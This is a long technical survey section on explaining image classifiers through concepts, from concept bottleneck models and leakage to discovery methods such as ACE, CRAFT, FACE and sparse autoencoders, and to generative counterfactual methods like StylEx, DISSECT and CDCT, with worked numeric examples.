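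One way to reduce leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Parisini and colleagues hold that this makes leakage impossible if the two parts are also trained independently, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes some leakage, though weaker, even with yes-or-no values. Other designs accept more leakage in return for accuracy. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a number, which tends to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Some models add a bypass from the image straight to the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts this bypass as a route for leakage too, but notes that removing it can greatly reduce accuracy.

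Researchers can now measure leakage, but a low score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each once on concepts from a discovery method. The excess information about the label was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

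### Lists written by a language model

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) presents the work of labelling concepts as necessary for explanations that clinicians can check directly. Some newer bottleneck models avoid this work, including the "label-free" models that *Concept Flow Models* (2026) cites. In a typical design, a language model receives the class names and lists visual features for each, such as "black and white stripes" for a zebra. A vision-language model, trained on captioned images, scores how well each image matches each phrase. A simple classifier then predicts the class from these scores. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) report in *FastCAV* that similar methods produce the vectors for TCAV from words instead of example pictures.

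These models still test a list that a person or program fixed in advance. The phrases come from what people have written about the classes, not from the classifier's behaviour. For pneumonia, a language model would probably list dense areas in the lung, but it would have no basis for listing the marker that one ward puts in the corner of its films. A longer list makes such omissions less likely, but these models can't report anything that isn't on it. Working without concept labels also creates a new problem, because nobody can tell whether the score for "dense area" tracks dense areas. The leakage measures of Parisini and colleagues need those labels too.

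### Missing, correlated and unused concepts

An analyst can extend the list of concepts, but somebody still has to think of each one. Graziani and colleagues accept that no one can test every possible concept, and suggest starting with general properties such as texture and adding others as experts ask for them. Schmalwasser and colleagues compute concept vectors without training a linear classifier, by taking the direction from the average of all the activations to the average for the concept images. This was 46 times faster on average and gave vectors of similar quality. The speedup makes long lists practical for large networks, some of which have over a million activations in the layer of interest.

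In principle, developers could notice that a bottleneck model is missing a concept because its accuracy should drop. Leakage, which is extra information carried in the concept scores, can hide much of that drop. With one well-chosen concept, the joint model for knee X-rays had an error of 0.44, hardly worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests studying this extra information for what it reveals.

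Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. Graziani and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and fitted vectors for two measurements, how elongated the digit is and how long its outline is. The vectors were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite. Whatever the network computes, a positive response to one will nearly always come with a negative response to the other, so the probe can't show which of the two matters. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to their "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties in the pictures used to fit the vector.

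Finally, a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Koh and colleagues object to probes in general on these grounds, since a probe may be able to read "narrow joint space" off the activations even though it has no effect on the grade. Graziani and colleagues point out that a good fit in the regression method shows only that the information is present. TCAV goes further by testing whether the score would change, but correlation can make its results misleading here too.

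A network might have two activations, a and b, and a class score equal to a. The concept being tested is b, which does not affect the score. If a is also high in the concept images, the linear classifier may return v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is (1, 0) for every image, so D(x) is always 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1. Repeating the procedure with new random images would not correct this, because the fault lies in the concept images, and the result would pass the significance test.

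Kim and colleagues partly address this problem with relative vectors, which separate striped pictures from dotted or meshed ones instead of from random ones. This cancels whatever the sets have in common. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention a recent method by Pahde and colleagues that reduces the influence of unrelated patterns on the vector. In the example, an analyst could get the right answer by choosing comparison pictures in which a is as high as in the concept pictures. The vector would then be (0, 1) and D(x) would be zero, but she would have to know about a to choose those pictures.

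## How are concepts extracted from a trained classifier's activations?

Discovery methods pass many images, or pieces of images, through the classifier and treat each pattern that recurs in the activations as a candidate concept, so they need no list of concepts. Researchers have developed these methods largely by fixing faults in earlier ones, starting with ACE.

### Clustering pieces of images

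ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) is the method with which Ghorbani and colleagues found the police van's tyres and the basketball players' jerseys. It explains one class at a time:

1. A segmentation program cuts each image of the class into 15, then 50, then 80 pieces. The three scales are meant to capture objects, parts of objects and textures.
2. The analyst stretches each piece to the size that the classifier expects and records its activations at a late layer.
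3. A clustering algorithm groups the pieces whose activations lie close together. Each cluster is a concept.
4. The analyst discards pieces that lie far from the centre of their cluster, such as a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van.
5. TCAV scores each cluster, with the cluster's own pieces as the concept images.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using 50 images per class. The resulting clusters were coherent. Thirty people who looked at sets of six pieces picked the odd one out correctly 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about what to call the concepts. When they described one in a single word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

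The classifier also relied on these clusters. On 1,000 new images, the five most important concepts were enough to recover roughly 80% of its original accuracy. Removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also scattered pieces of the four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 classes, including "zebra", the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so it seems to recognise those classes by their parts, however they are arranged.

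The second step is the weakest. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that ACE fills the space around each piece with an average colour and then rescales it. A tyre enlarged to fill the frame, on a plain background, looks unlike anything in the training data. The fill colour can itself affect the network, and rescaling removes the information that tyres are smaller than vans. A cluster may therefore reflect how ACE cut out the pieces. Grobrügge and colleagues also point out that ACE discards outliers without measuring how much information this loses.

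### How much of the classifier do the concepts cover?

Yeh and colleagues (2020) addressed this loss with ConceptSHAP, which measures completeness. For a set of concepts, they define it as

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_classifier − A_chance)

Completeness is (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_classifier − A_chance), where A_classifier is the original classifier's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. A_concepts is the accuracy when a small trained network turns the concept scores back into activations and the classifier's own head predicts from them. If the classifier is 80% accurate, guessing gives 10%, and the concepts alone give 66%, completeness is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8.

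ConceptSHAP searches for directions in activation space that maximize A_concepts, rather than clustering pieces first and checking completeness afterwards. Extra terms in the objective favor directions that each match a group of similar patches and differ from one another.

The method then divides the credit among the concepts using Shapley values, which average each concept's contribution over every possible order of adding them, as the cost-sharing rule did for pixels. Suppose tyres alone have a completeness of 0.6, police logos alone 0.5, and both together 0.8.

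- Tyres add 0.6 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their share is 0.45.
- Logos add 0.5 or 0.2, so their share is 0.35.

The shares sum to 0.8, as they should. With ten concepts there are 1,024 subsets to evaluate, so exact values quickly become expensive.

A high completeness score shows that the concepts preserve the information the head needs, but not that a person could recognise them. The small network can also use information in the concept scores that is unrelated to the concepts' apparent meaning, as in leakage in a bottleneck model. Grobrügge and colleagues add that Yeh and colleagues gave few visual examples and did not run a rigorous user study comparing their method with similar ones.

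### Activations as sums of parts

Clustering assigns each piece of an image to exactly one concept, although a single patch may show both a tyre and a logo. Matrix factorisation lets a patch contain several concepts in different amounts. Collect the activations of n patches in a table A, with one row per patch. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a concept, written as a vector of activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. In non-negative matrix factorisation, no entry of U or V can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. This constraint suits layers whose activations are never negative.

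Take a layer with three activations and a factorisation with two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with U = (1, 1) contains one unit of each, so its rebuilt activations are

1 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 2)

Suppose the head computes the class score with weights (1, −1, 0). The first concept contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the second contributes 3 × (−1) = −3, so the score is −1.

Two methods of this kind are ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) and Fel and colleagues' CRAFT. ICE passes the whole image through the network and factorises the activations at each position of a convolutional layer, which avoids pasting segments on a blank background. CRAFT uses square crops of the image, which need rescaling but no filling. It can also split a concept into sub-concepts by factorising it again.

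ICE ranks concepts by their TCAV scores, while CRAFT ranks them by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the score depends on each concept. The analyst multiplies each entry of U by a random number between 0 and 1, records the score, and repeats this many times. In the example, the score becomes 2m₁ − 3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers. Its variance is proportional to 2² + 3² = 13, so the first concept has an index of 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and the second 9/13 ≈ 0.69. The second concept ranks higher, but the index doesn't include the sign, so an analyst would need the signed contributions to see that this concept counts against the class.

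The analyst also has to choose the number of concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues consider the numbers used in earlier work, 10 in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT, arbitrary. Too few concepts may put tyres and logos in the same row of V, while too many may give front and side views of tyres separate rows. *FACE* (2025) tested 5 to 50 concepts and found that its faithfulness scores rose steeply up to 25 and then levelled off. That is a reasonable argument for using 25 on everyday photographs, but weak evidence about the right number for chest X-rays.

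### Preserving the predictions

ICE and CRAFT choose U and V to rebuild the activations as closely as possible, regardless of how the errors affect the head's output. A small error in activations the head uses can change the prediction. Suppose the crop's true activations were (2.8, 2.4, 2) and the factorisation rebuilt them as (2, 3, 2). The squared error is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the score changes from 0.4 to −1. If the true activations had been (2, 3, 4), the squared error would be 4, but the score would stay at −1 because the head ignores the third activation.

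FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) therefore adds a penalty for changing the predictions. It minimises

½‖A − UV‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

where p stands for the class probabilities from the original activations and q for those from the rebuilt ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p_c × log(p_c/q_c) over the classes c, and is zero if the probabilities agree. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

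The paper compared the three methods on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, with 25 concepts each. These are the averages for ten ImageNet classes and two convolutional networks:

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the activations, ResNet-34 | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Change in the predictions (KL), ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Error in the activations, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
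| Change in the predictions (KL), MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |

ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately but changed the predictions most. In the worst case the paper reports, the class "train", ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of the images from CRAFT's rebuilt activations, compared with 100% from FACE's. FACE minimises KL directly, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising, and with ResNet-34 its lead over CRAFT is small. Removing the most important concepts from the activations is a more independent test, and it reduced accuracy more with FACE's concepts than with CRAFT's.

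The paper also proves that a small KL limits how far the probabilities can move, because the sum of |p_c − q_c| is at most √(2 × KL). At a KL of 0.22, one class's probability can still shift by up to 0.33, so the guarantee is loose at the values FACE reached.

Requiring the extracted concepts to preserve the classifier's predictions can change the explanation. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. If FACE is right, the classifier may be judging hair colour partly by how old the face looks. *FACE* did not test whether people find its concepts easier or harder to understand. The method works only with convolutional networks.

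### Concepts with more than one dimension

The methods so far represent a concept as a cluster centre or a single direction. But a wheel looks different from the side and at an angle, and one direction may not be enough to represent both views. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, lets a concept be a linear subspace spanned by several directions. It groups activation vectors that lie in the same subspace, then finds the main directions within each group.

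Any activation vector then splits into one part per concept, plus a remainder:

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k + a_rest

If the head is linear with weights w, the class score splits in the same way (apart from a constant):

w · a = w · a₁ + w · a₂ + … + w · a_k + w · a_rest

The contributions always add up to the score because the remainder includes whatever the concepts leave out, so the exact sum is no evidence that the concepts are good. The size of the remainder matters instead. The formula also needs a linear head, so using it earlier in the network requires approximating the later layers.

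MCD shows its concepts as blocky heatmaps, which people find hard to tell apart. To fix this, Grobrügge and colleagues developed HU-MCD ("HU" stands for "human-understandable"), which cuts up images with the Segment Anything Model, a large segmentation network trained on human-annotated outlines. It passes each image through the classifier with a mask instead of pasting the pieces on a blank background, and at each layer after the first it discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. HU-MCD also sets the number of concepts to the average number of segments per image, so the number is no longer arbitrary.

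Forty-one people took a test on the concepts of ten ImageNet classes. Each question showed an image with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, and participants chose the concept the region belonged to. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts that participants called recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
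| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61% | 38% | 38% |

ACE does much worse here than the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues reported, but this task is harder. Spotting an intruder requires only that one cluster be coherent, whereas here people had to distinguish five concepts of the same class. Telling concepts apart is probably closer to what a user needs.

HU-MCD also found a concept for "tailed frog" that consisted of human hands, which may be a shortcut. But its segmentation model tends to pick out things that people would outline. The exposure of an X-ray has no outline, so HU-MCD may be less likely than CRAFT or ICE to find it.

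### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above usually describe one class with a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder learns a single dictionary for all classes, often with more entries than the layer has neurons. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things.

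A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation vector a, it computes

u = ReLU((a − b)W + c)

â = uV + b

The encoder's weights W and offsets b and c turn the activations into a list u of non-negative amounts, one per dictionary entry. The decoder adds up the entries, which are the rows of V, in those amounts. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. Raising λ leaves fewer nonzero amounts for each image but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

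The Top-K rule replaces the second term by keeping the K largest values that the encoder computes and setting the rest to zero. With K = 2 and values of 0.9, −0.2, 1.4 and 0.3, the result is u = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0). The analyst can set the number of active entries directly instead of finding a suitable λ by trial and error. But whether an entry is active now also depends on the other values, so a concept's entry can be set to zero even when the concept is present in the image.

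The choice of rule affects what the autoencoder finds. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several types of sparse autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 dictionary entries and about ten active per image. The most frequently used entries looked like whole digits with the ReLU rule and like pen strokes with Top-K. Both are reasonable ways to describe a digit, so an analyst who saw only one dictionary might take its entries for the natural parts of the data.

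Costa and colleagues also argue that an encoder which computes all the amounts in one step works best when dictionary entries are nearly at right angles, and does poorly with correlated features. Their alternative picks the best-matching entry, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what is left. On handwritten digits, it tended to pick a rough digit first and then strokes that refined it. The method may also help with correlated factors in medical images, but the evidence that its concepts are interpretable comes from the digits.

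### One equation, many solutions

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write most of these methods as the same problem. All of them look for tables U and V with A ≈ UV, and differ mainly in their restrictions:

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| ACE | Each row of U contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so each piece has one concept |
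| CRAFT | No entry of U or V is negative |
| Archetypal analysis | Each row of V is a weighted average of real activation vectors |
| Top-K sparse autoencoder | An encoder computes U, and each row has at most K non-zero entries |

FACE also fits the scheme, with CRAFT's restrictions and a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions. Where ICE fits is less clear, because Rocchi and colleagues list it as having concepts at right angles to one another, whereas *FACE* and Grobrügge and colleagues describe it as non-negative factorisation.

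The non-negative combinations of the rows of V form a cone. A concept bottleneck model also defines such a cone, but its directions come from human labels. Discovery methods have to choose the cone from the activations alone, and several cones can contain the same data.

In the earlier example, the concepts were (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and the crop (2, 3, 2) contained one unit of each. The vectors (1, 3, 1.5) and (1, 0, 0.5) also add up to (2, 3, 2). They can rebuild every other crop in the collection just as well, provided that none contains more than twice as much of the old second concept as of the old first. The activations and the score of −1 are unchanged, but the contributions are now −2 and 1 instead of 2 and −3. FACE's penalty is the same for both pairs, so it cannot be used to choose between them, because it depends only on the product UV, which does not change.

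Sparse autoencoders have the same ambiguity in practice. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or random starting values produce very different dictionaries that rebuild the activations about equally well. An analyst who finds an entry for "tube in the chest" may therefore not find it again after retraining the autoencoder, even though the classifier has not changed.

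One test uses a bottleneck model's concepts as a partial reference, since a good dictionary should contain them along with much else. It compared trained Top-K autoencoders with random ones. On ResNet-50's activations for ImageNet, the trained dictionary's amounts predicted 71% of the variation in the bottleneck's concept scores, and the random dictionary's predicted 32%. For photographs of birds the figures were 96% and 85%, so even random directions preserve a lot of information. A second measure is the share of the bottleneck's directions that lies inside the autoencoder's cone. On ImageNet it was 0.17 for the trained dictionary and 0.87 for the random one, because a wide random cone contains almost everything. Neither score is much use without a random dictionary for comparison.

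Sparse autoencoders may also split one concept into several, and the penalty itself can cause this. Suppose "stripes" and "horse shape" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a zebra image contains one unit of each. With two separate entries, the amounts penalized add up to 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry for "striped horse" rebuilds the same activations with an amount of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If zebras are common enough, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning that entry, and others for striped cats and striped shirts, instead of a general one for stripes.

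In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and study when an entry can pick out that set. With the ReLU rule, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a group of images at the edge of the data but not a group surrounded by other images. Isolating a surrounded group takes several boundaries, so several entries have to be active together.

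In a test on photographs of ten kinds of things, using activations from DINOv3, a large image encoder, the best single ReLU entry for "tench", a fish, had an F1 score of 0.446, where 1 means that it was active on all the tench and nothing else. Requiring five entries to be active at once raised the score to 0.768. An entry that seems to respond to unrelated things may thus be one of several that together identify a well-defined concept, which naming entries one by one would miss. The result depends on the design, though, since a single Top-K entry gave the best score for 12 of 15 classes (these ten and five classes of text).

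A related fault is absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive on some examples it should cover because a more specific entry activates instead. Zhang and colleagues studied it in a language model, where an entry that roughly matched words starting with "s" did not activate on 682 of them, and 306 of those activated an entry for "st" instead. In an image classifier, an entry that appears to stand for tubes could similarly stay inactive on one common type of tube. An analyst who relied on that entry would underestimate how often tubes affect the prediction.

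### Classifiers rebuilt on discovered concepts

Once a method has found a dictionary of concepts, a simple head that uses only those concepts can replace the classifier's own. This produces a concept bottleneck model without a list of concepts written in advance. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model from CRAFT's concepts. The model measures how closely an image's activations align with each concept, keeps the K best-aligned concepts, and feeds their scores to a linear classifier with few non-zero weights.

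They compared it on ImageNet with bottlenecks whose concepts came from a language model:

| | Accuracy | Concepts that affect the scores for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | |
| Discovered concepts, all kept | 79.8% | 3,000 |
| Discovered concepts, Top-K | 79.3% | 42 |
| Language-model concepts (Label-free CBM) | 78.1% | 4,238 |
| Language-model concepts (VLG-CBM) | 78.8% | 3,019 |

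The discovered concepts did slightly better, with far fewer concepts active at a time. But VLG-CBM was slightly more accurate on bird species (75.4% against 75.0%). In a user study, most people found explanations from discovered concepts easier to understand than those from Label-free CBM.

Earlier research found that bottlenecks can reach good accuracy with many random concepts, which suggests that the head can extract the class from almost any large set of scores. Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random ones and varied K, the number of active concepts. As K fell, accuracy dropped quickly with random concepts but stayed high with discovered ones. This is good evidence that the discovered directions carry more class information than random ones, and that a small K, which makes explanations easier to read, also limits leakage.

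Still, the rebuilt model is a different classifier. Its accuracy is almost the same as the original's, but the two could weight the evidence differently or make mistakes on different images. The rebuilt model's weights explain its own predictions, but for a hospital that keeps using the original, they are only a hypothesis about how that model works.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) start from a sparse autoencoder instead. They remove rarely active entries, as long as this barely affects the classifier's performance. To get a short name for each remaining entry, they show GPT-4.1 (a language model that also accepts images) ten pictures that activate the entry and ten that don't. They then merge entries whose names mean nearly the same thing.

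They regard each name as a guess about what the autoencoder's entry responds to, so they do not use the entries themselves as the bottleneck. Instead, GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, and they train a new layer to predict those marks from the classifier's activations. The resulting scores should fit their names better, but they depend on what GPT-4.1 can recognise and name. If an entry responded to a subtle texture and GPT-4.1 called it "rough skin", the new layer would learn to detect rough skin, and the original pattern could be lost.

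According to MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (March 2026), the model uses only five concepts for each prediction. It was more accurate than other bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, but ordinary networks were still more accurate, and De Santis and colleagues have yet to solve leakage. *AnyBottle* (2026) also starts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but adds concepts one at a time based on how an existing classifier behaves, and stops when the selection stabilises.

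Some methods deliberately discard some of the concepts they find. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model scores the discovered concepts and discards those with low scores. It is told to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, useful for telling classes apart and "free of shortcuts", which rules out descriptions of the background. This makes sense for building a more trustworthy classifier, but a developer who wants to know whether an existing classifier relies on the background would have to inspect the concepts before they are filtered.

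## How can a generated image show what a classifier responds to?

Methods that extract concepts from activations usually show them as patches cut from real photographs. A patch can show an object such as a tyre or a police logo, but it can't show a change such as a heart becoming larger or a whole X-ray becoming darker. A counterfactual image can show these changes, and the analyst can run it through the classifier and compare its score with the original's.

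### One attribute at a time

Some earlier generative methods morph an image from one class into another, for example a lion into a cheetah. *Explaining in Style* (2021), the paper that introduced StylEx, objects that such a morph changes every relevant attribute at once. Suppose that abnormal X-rays in some collection tend to show larger hearts, darker exposure and more tubes. These are invented changes in the "abnormal" score of two classifiers:

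| Edit | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes (the morph) | +3 | +3 |
| Larger heart only | +3 | 0 |
| Darker exposure only | 0 | +1 |
| Added tube only | 0 | +2 |

The morph looks the same and has the same effect for both classifiers. Only the separate edits show that B ignores the heart and relies on two shortcuts.

Testing edits one at a time can miss combinations, though. If a classifier's score rises only when the heart is large and the film is dark, neither change alone will have any effect. StylEx therefore also searches for sets of changes that affect the score in combination.

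### Training a generator around the classifier

StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator produces an image through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called style coordinates, that control its output. The space of these coordinates is called StyleSpace. Wu and colleagues had already found that a single coordinate often controls one visible property. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so its coordinates may not control the properties that the classifier uses.

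StylEx brings the classifier into the training. An encoder E turns the image x into a vector, and the system appends the classifier's output C(x) to it. From this longer vector it computes the style coordinates, and the generator G draws a copy:

x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the adversarial loss of any GAN, which favours realistic images.
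- L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty that keeps the generator's output changing smoothly.
- L_rec is the reconstruction loss. It adds up the pixel differences between x and x′, their distance on LPIPS (a learned measure of visual difference), and the difference between their encodings.
- L_cls is KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), which penalises a copy that the classifier scores differently from the original.

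The last term matters most when the evidence is small. For example, a classifier might consider a photograph of a retina 90% likely to show disease. L_cls is about 0.04 if the generator's copy scores 80%, but about 1.76 if the generator leaves out the lesions and the copy scores 10%. The other losses might barely increase when the lesions are missing, since the lesions cover few pixels and a healthy retina looks realistic.

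This probably explains why, when the researchers trained a generator on retinal images without the classifier, all its images came out as "healthy". The features that made the classifier detect disease never appeared in them, so changing the generator's style coordinates could not reveal those features.

### Searching for the coordinates that matter

The trained generator has many style coordinates, most of them irrelevant to the classifier. A search procedure called AttFind picks out the useful ones. To explain "abnormal", it starts with images that the classifier calls normal and repeats these steps:

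1. Move each coordinate up and down in each image, redraw the image, and record the change in the "abnormal" score.
2. Average the changes over the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. Remove the images whose score rose by more than a threshold t, since this coordinate is enough to explain them.

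The search stops when no images remain or when it has found the desired number of coordinates. Here is an invented example with four X-rays, three coordinates and t = 1:

| X-ray | Larger heart | Darker exposure | Added tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Average in round 1 | **1.2** | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Average in round 2 (X-rays 3 and 4) | | 0.2 | **1.35** |

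AttFind selects heart size first and removes X-rays 1 and 2. It then selects the tube, removes X-rays 3 and 4, and stops. A ranking by the first-round averages would have put exposure second, leaving X-rays 3 and 4 unexplained.

But AttFind never reports exposure, even though exposure has a large effect on the first two X-rays. The procedure looks for a short list of factors that covers the images, so a factor missing from the list may still affect the classifier. A developer looking for shortcuts could raise t, which would keep more images in the search, or inspect the first-round averages as well as the list.

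To explain a single image, the analyst can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on that image alone, or use a greedy search that adds one change at a time until the classifier's decision flips. In one example from *Explaining in Style*, three changes to an image of a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classifier's output to healthy.

### What StylEx achieved

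The researchers tested how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision, using 1,000 random images for each task. They compared StylEx with a version trained without the classifier and with Wu and colleagues' method of choosing the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

| Task | Wu and colleagues | StylEx without the classifier in training | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
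| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

Training the generator with the classifier made a large difference for images of retinas and leaves, where the signs are subtle. It made almost none for faces, presumably because an ordinary face generator already draws glasses and moustaches well enough.

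Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes usually weren't enough to flip the classifier's decision. With 40 changes, StylEx flipped the decision for 94% of the images, but an explanation with 40 parts is not much easier to read than a morph.

A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two new animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right more often with StylEx than with Wu and colleagues' coordinates in three cases: 96% against 78% for perceived gender, 98% against 85% for perceived age, and 93% against 65% for cats and dogs. There was little difference for leaves (92% against 91%).

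Other participants described each change in one to four words. All of them mentioned glasses when describing the age classifier's top attribute. These are good results for familiar subjects, but neither part of the study used the retinal images.

### Separating what matters from what doesn't

A year before StylEx, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, put the classifier directly into the objective of a VAE. They divide its latent variables into a "causal" group z_A, which should affect the classifier's output Y, and a second group z_B for the remaining variation. Training maximises

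I(z_A; Y) + λ × D

where I is mutual information and D measures how well the generated images match the real data. If moving z_A takes the probability of "8" from near 0 to near 1, I is high. If it only makes the pen stroke thicker and the classifier doesn't care, I is zero.

They tested the method on a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, using one causal variable and seven others. Changing the causal variable opened and closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, while changing the others altered features such as thickness and slant without affecting the output. On pictures of t-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing a causal variable with a random value made the classifier much less accurate, but replacing any of the others barely changed its accuracy.

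The objective does not require each causal variable to represent a single property. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds only when two conditions both hold. With a small λ, both causal variables represent nearly the same diagonal direction, which changes the two properties at once. A larger λ separates the directions. The choice of λ can therefore determine whether a viewer sees two concepts or the same mixture twice. The researchers also caution that mutual information generally measures correlation, and that calling the variables causal depends on their model's assumptions, including that the latent variables are independent.

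### Requiring the concepts to differ

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem of duplicate concepts. Its generator receives an image, a concept's index k, and a target probability. It must alter the image through concept k so that the classifier gives roughly that probability. Other losses train the generator to make realistic images and to be able to undo its edits.

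The new component is a network called the concept disentangler, which takes the image before and after the edit and predicts which concept k was changed. Its loss is −log(p), where p is the probability it gives to the right concept. The loss is close to zero when the edits are easy to tell apart, and −log(½) ≈ 0.69 when two concepts produce identical edits, because the disentangler can then do no better than chance. The generator is also trained to reduce this loss, so it has to make the concepts visibly different.

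In one test, a classifier accepted computer-drawn scenes in which the object was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT found both colours. A version without the disentangler could also learn two concepts but learned the same one twice. In another test, the researchers trained a smile detector on photographs in which everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else did. One of DISSECT's two concepts mainly made the hair blond, and the other tended to add a fringe.

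In both tests the researchers knew there were two concepts to find and asked for two. Distinct edits may also have no effect on the classifier's decision. In the test with coloured scenes, one modified VAE produced concepts that a separate network could tell apart 100% of the time, yet none of its edits made the classifier accept a scene. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that DISSECT may miss some of a classifier's biases and that some of its concepts may have no clear meaning. They did not test whether people understood the concepts.

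### Finding concepts with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can generate a new image by starting from noise and cleaning it up in steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, which needs less computation. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, use one in a method called CDCT:

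1. Add some noise to a photograph and let the diffusion model remove it. At each step, use the classifier's gradient to push the image towards another class, and save the intermediate pictures.
2. Train a VAE on all these pictures, so that its latent variables describe the changes that moved the classifier.
3. Vary each latent variable in turn, and keep those that raise the probability of a class the most.

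The diffusion stage edits images to minimise the classifier's error on the target class, and the VAE stage uses the usual VAE objective plus extra terms for accurate reconstruction.

The researchers applied CDCT to a network that distinguishes eight kinds of skin lesion, training the VAE on about 1.86 million pictures. Several latent variables raised the predicted probability of melanoma by darkening the lesion and lightening the skin around it. Another raised it by adding dark corners to the photograph, and reversing that change favoured a harmless mole. Dark corners come from how the photograph was taken, so they are very likely a shortcut. A redder image also favoured a mole. Physicians have used generated images to audit other skin classifiers.

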